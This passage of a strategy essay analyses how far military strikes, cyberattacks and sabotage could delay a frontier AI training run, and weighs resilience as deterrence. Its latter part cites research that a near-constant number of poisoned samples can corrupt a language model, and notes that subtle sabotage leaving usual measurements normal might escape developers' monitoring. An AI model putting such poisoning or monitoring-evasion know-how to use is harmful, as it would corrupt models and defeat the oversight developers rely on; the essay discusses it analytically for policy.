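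### Repeated, wider and quieter attacks

The attacker can also hit the replacement, which would be easy to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judges that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably track sites of about 10,000. It expects the search for large data centers to take days or weeks.

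Each repeat strike adds less delay than the attacker might hope. Suppose the attacker destroys the replacement cluster in the 40-day example after 30 days of training. If the developer has a day-old checkpoint and another cluster of the same speed, the second strike adds 22 days. To push the total delay past six months, the attacker would need seven such repeat strikes. Each would be an act of war against a country that now expects further attacks.

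But the United States doesn't have seven spare clusters of that size. In late November 2026, only four sites besides Colossus 2 had 770,000 H100e or close to it. If an attacker destroyed all five at once, the developer would have to use smaller sites, of which at least four probably had 220,000 H100e or more. Joined using DiLoCo, those four could finish the run about 62 to 97 days late. If the joined training failed and the developer had to use just one of them, the delay would be 186 to 221 days, which is longer than Delaney's six-month mark. A wide strike's success may therefore depend on whether the defender has rehearsed training across several sites.

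A wider attack could also target the chip factories. In its treaty scenario, Forethought notes that the victim can quickly rebuild unless the attacker destroys the factories too. To prevent rebuilding, the attacker would have to destroy much of an advanced economy, which makes the threat harder to believe. The same treaty would let each country keep some chips in cold storage, outside the reach of the mutual threat. Those chips could become a replacement cluster if a powered hall was ready for them.

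The danger of nuclear war limits all these options. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state could eliminate its rival's AI programme, and notes that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. In the strike model, an effective attack would need to hit several dozen targets, and a Chinese first strike on the United States is almost infeasible. Delaney lists nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere among the possible attacks. These could damage grids and electronics across the continent and set AI back by years, and redirection would help little because the spare clusters would be damaged too. However, it is hard to imagine a government choosing such an attack over a negotiated limit on AI.

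For this reason, Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, and redirection is a poor defence against some of these. If an attacker corrupts the training data or the model, the damage moves to the new cluster with the checkpoint. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew, so an attacker would not need much more poisoned data for a frontier model than for a small one.

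The same formula applies to sabotage of the training run. If engineers discover damage that began 20 training days earlier and take ten days to trace it, they must then repeat those 20 days, so the run finishes 30 days late even with the cluster intact and running at full speed. That is close to the 40-day delay from a bomb, at far less risk to the attacker. MIRI expects developers to notice such interference because they watch the model's performance closely during pre-training. They would be less likely to notice a subtle change that left the usual measurements normal.

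### Resilience as deterrence

RAND researchers have proposed reducing the reward for an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A standby contract for a replacement cluster would fit both proposals. A rival has less reason to order a strike if it knows that one will delay the leading project by only 26 days.

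Hendrycks and Khoja see a danger in this and advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that others could take for a drastic escalation, because rivals fear a project that nobody can stop. A rival that has lost confidence in small attacks might negotiate, but it might also plan a larger attack or strike before the preparations are complete. A government could reduce the risk of an early strike by letting rivals inspect what it trains on the replacement cluster. MIRI proposes an agreement that would apply limits much earlier, to making advanced chips and concentrating them in data centers. A state would then have to do something visible to break the agreement, long before it had a training run that rivals would want to bomb.
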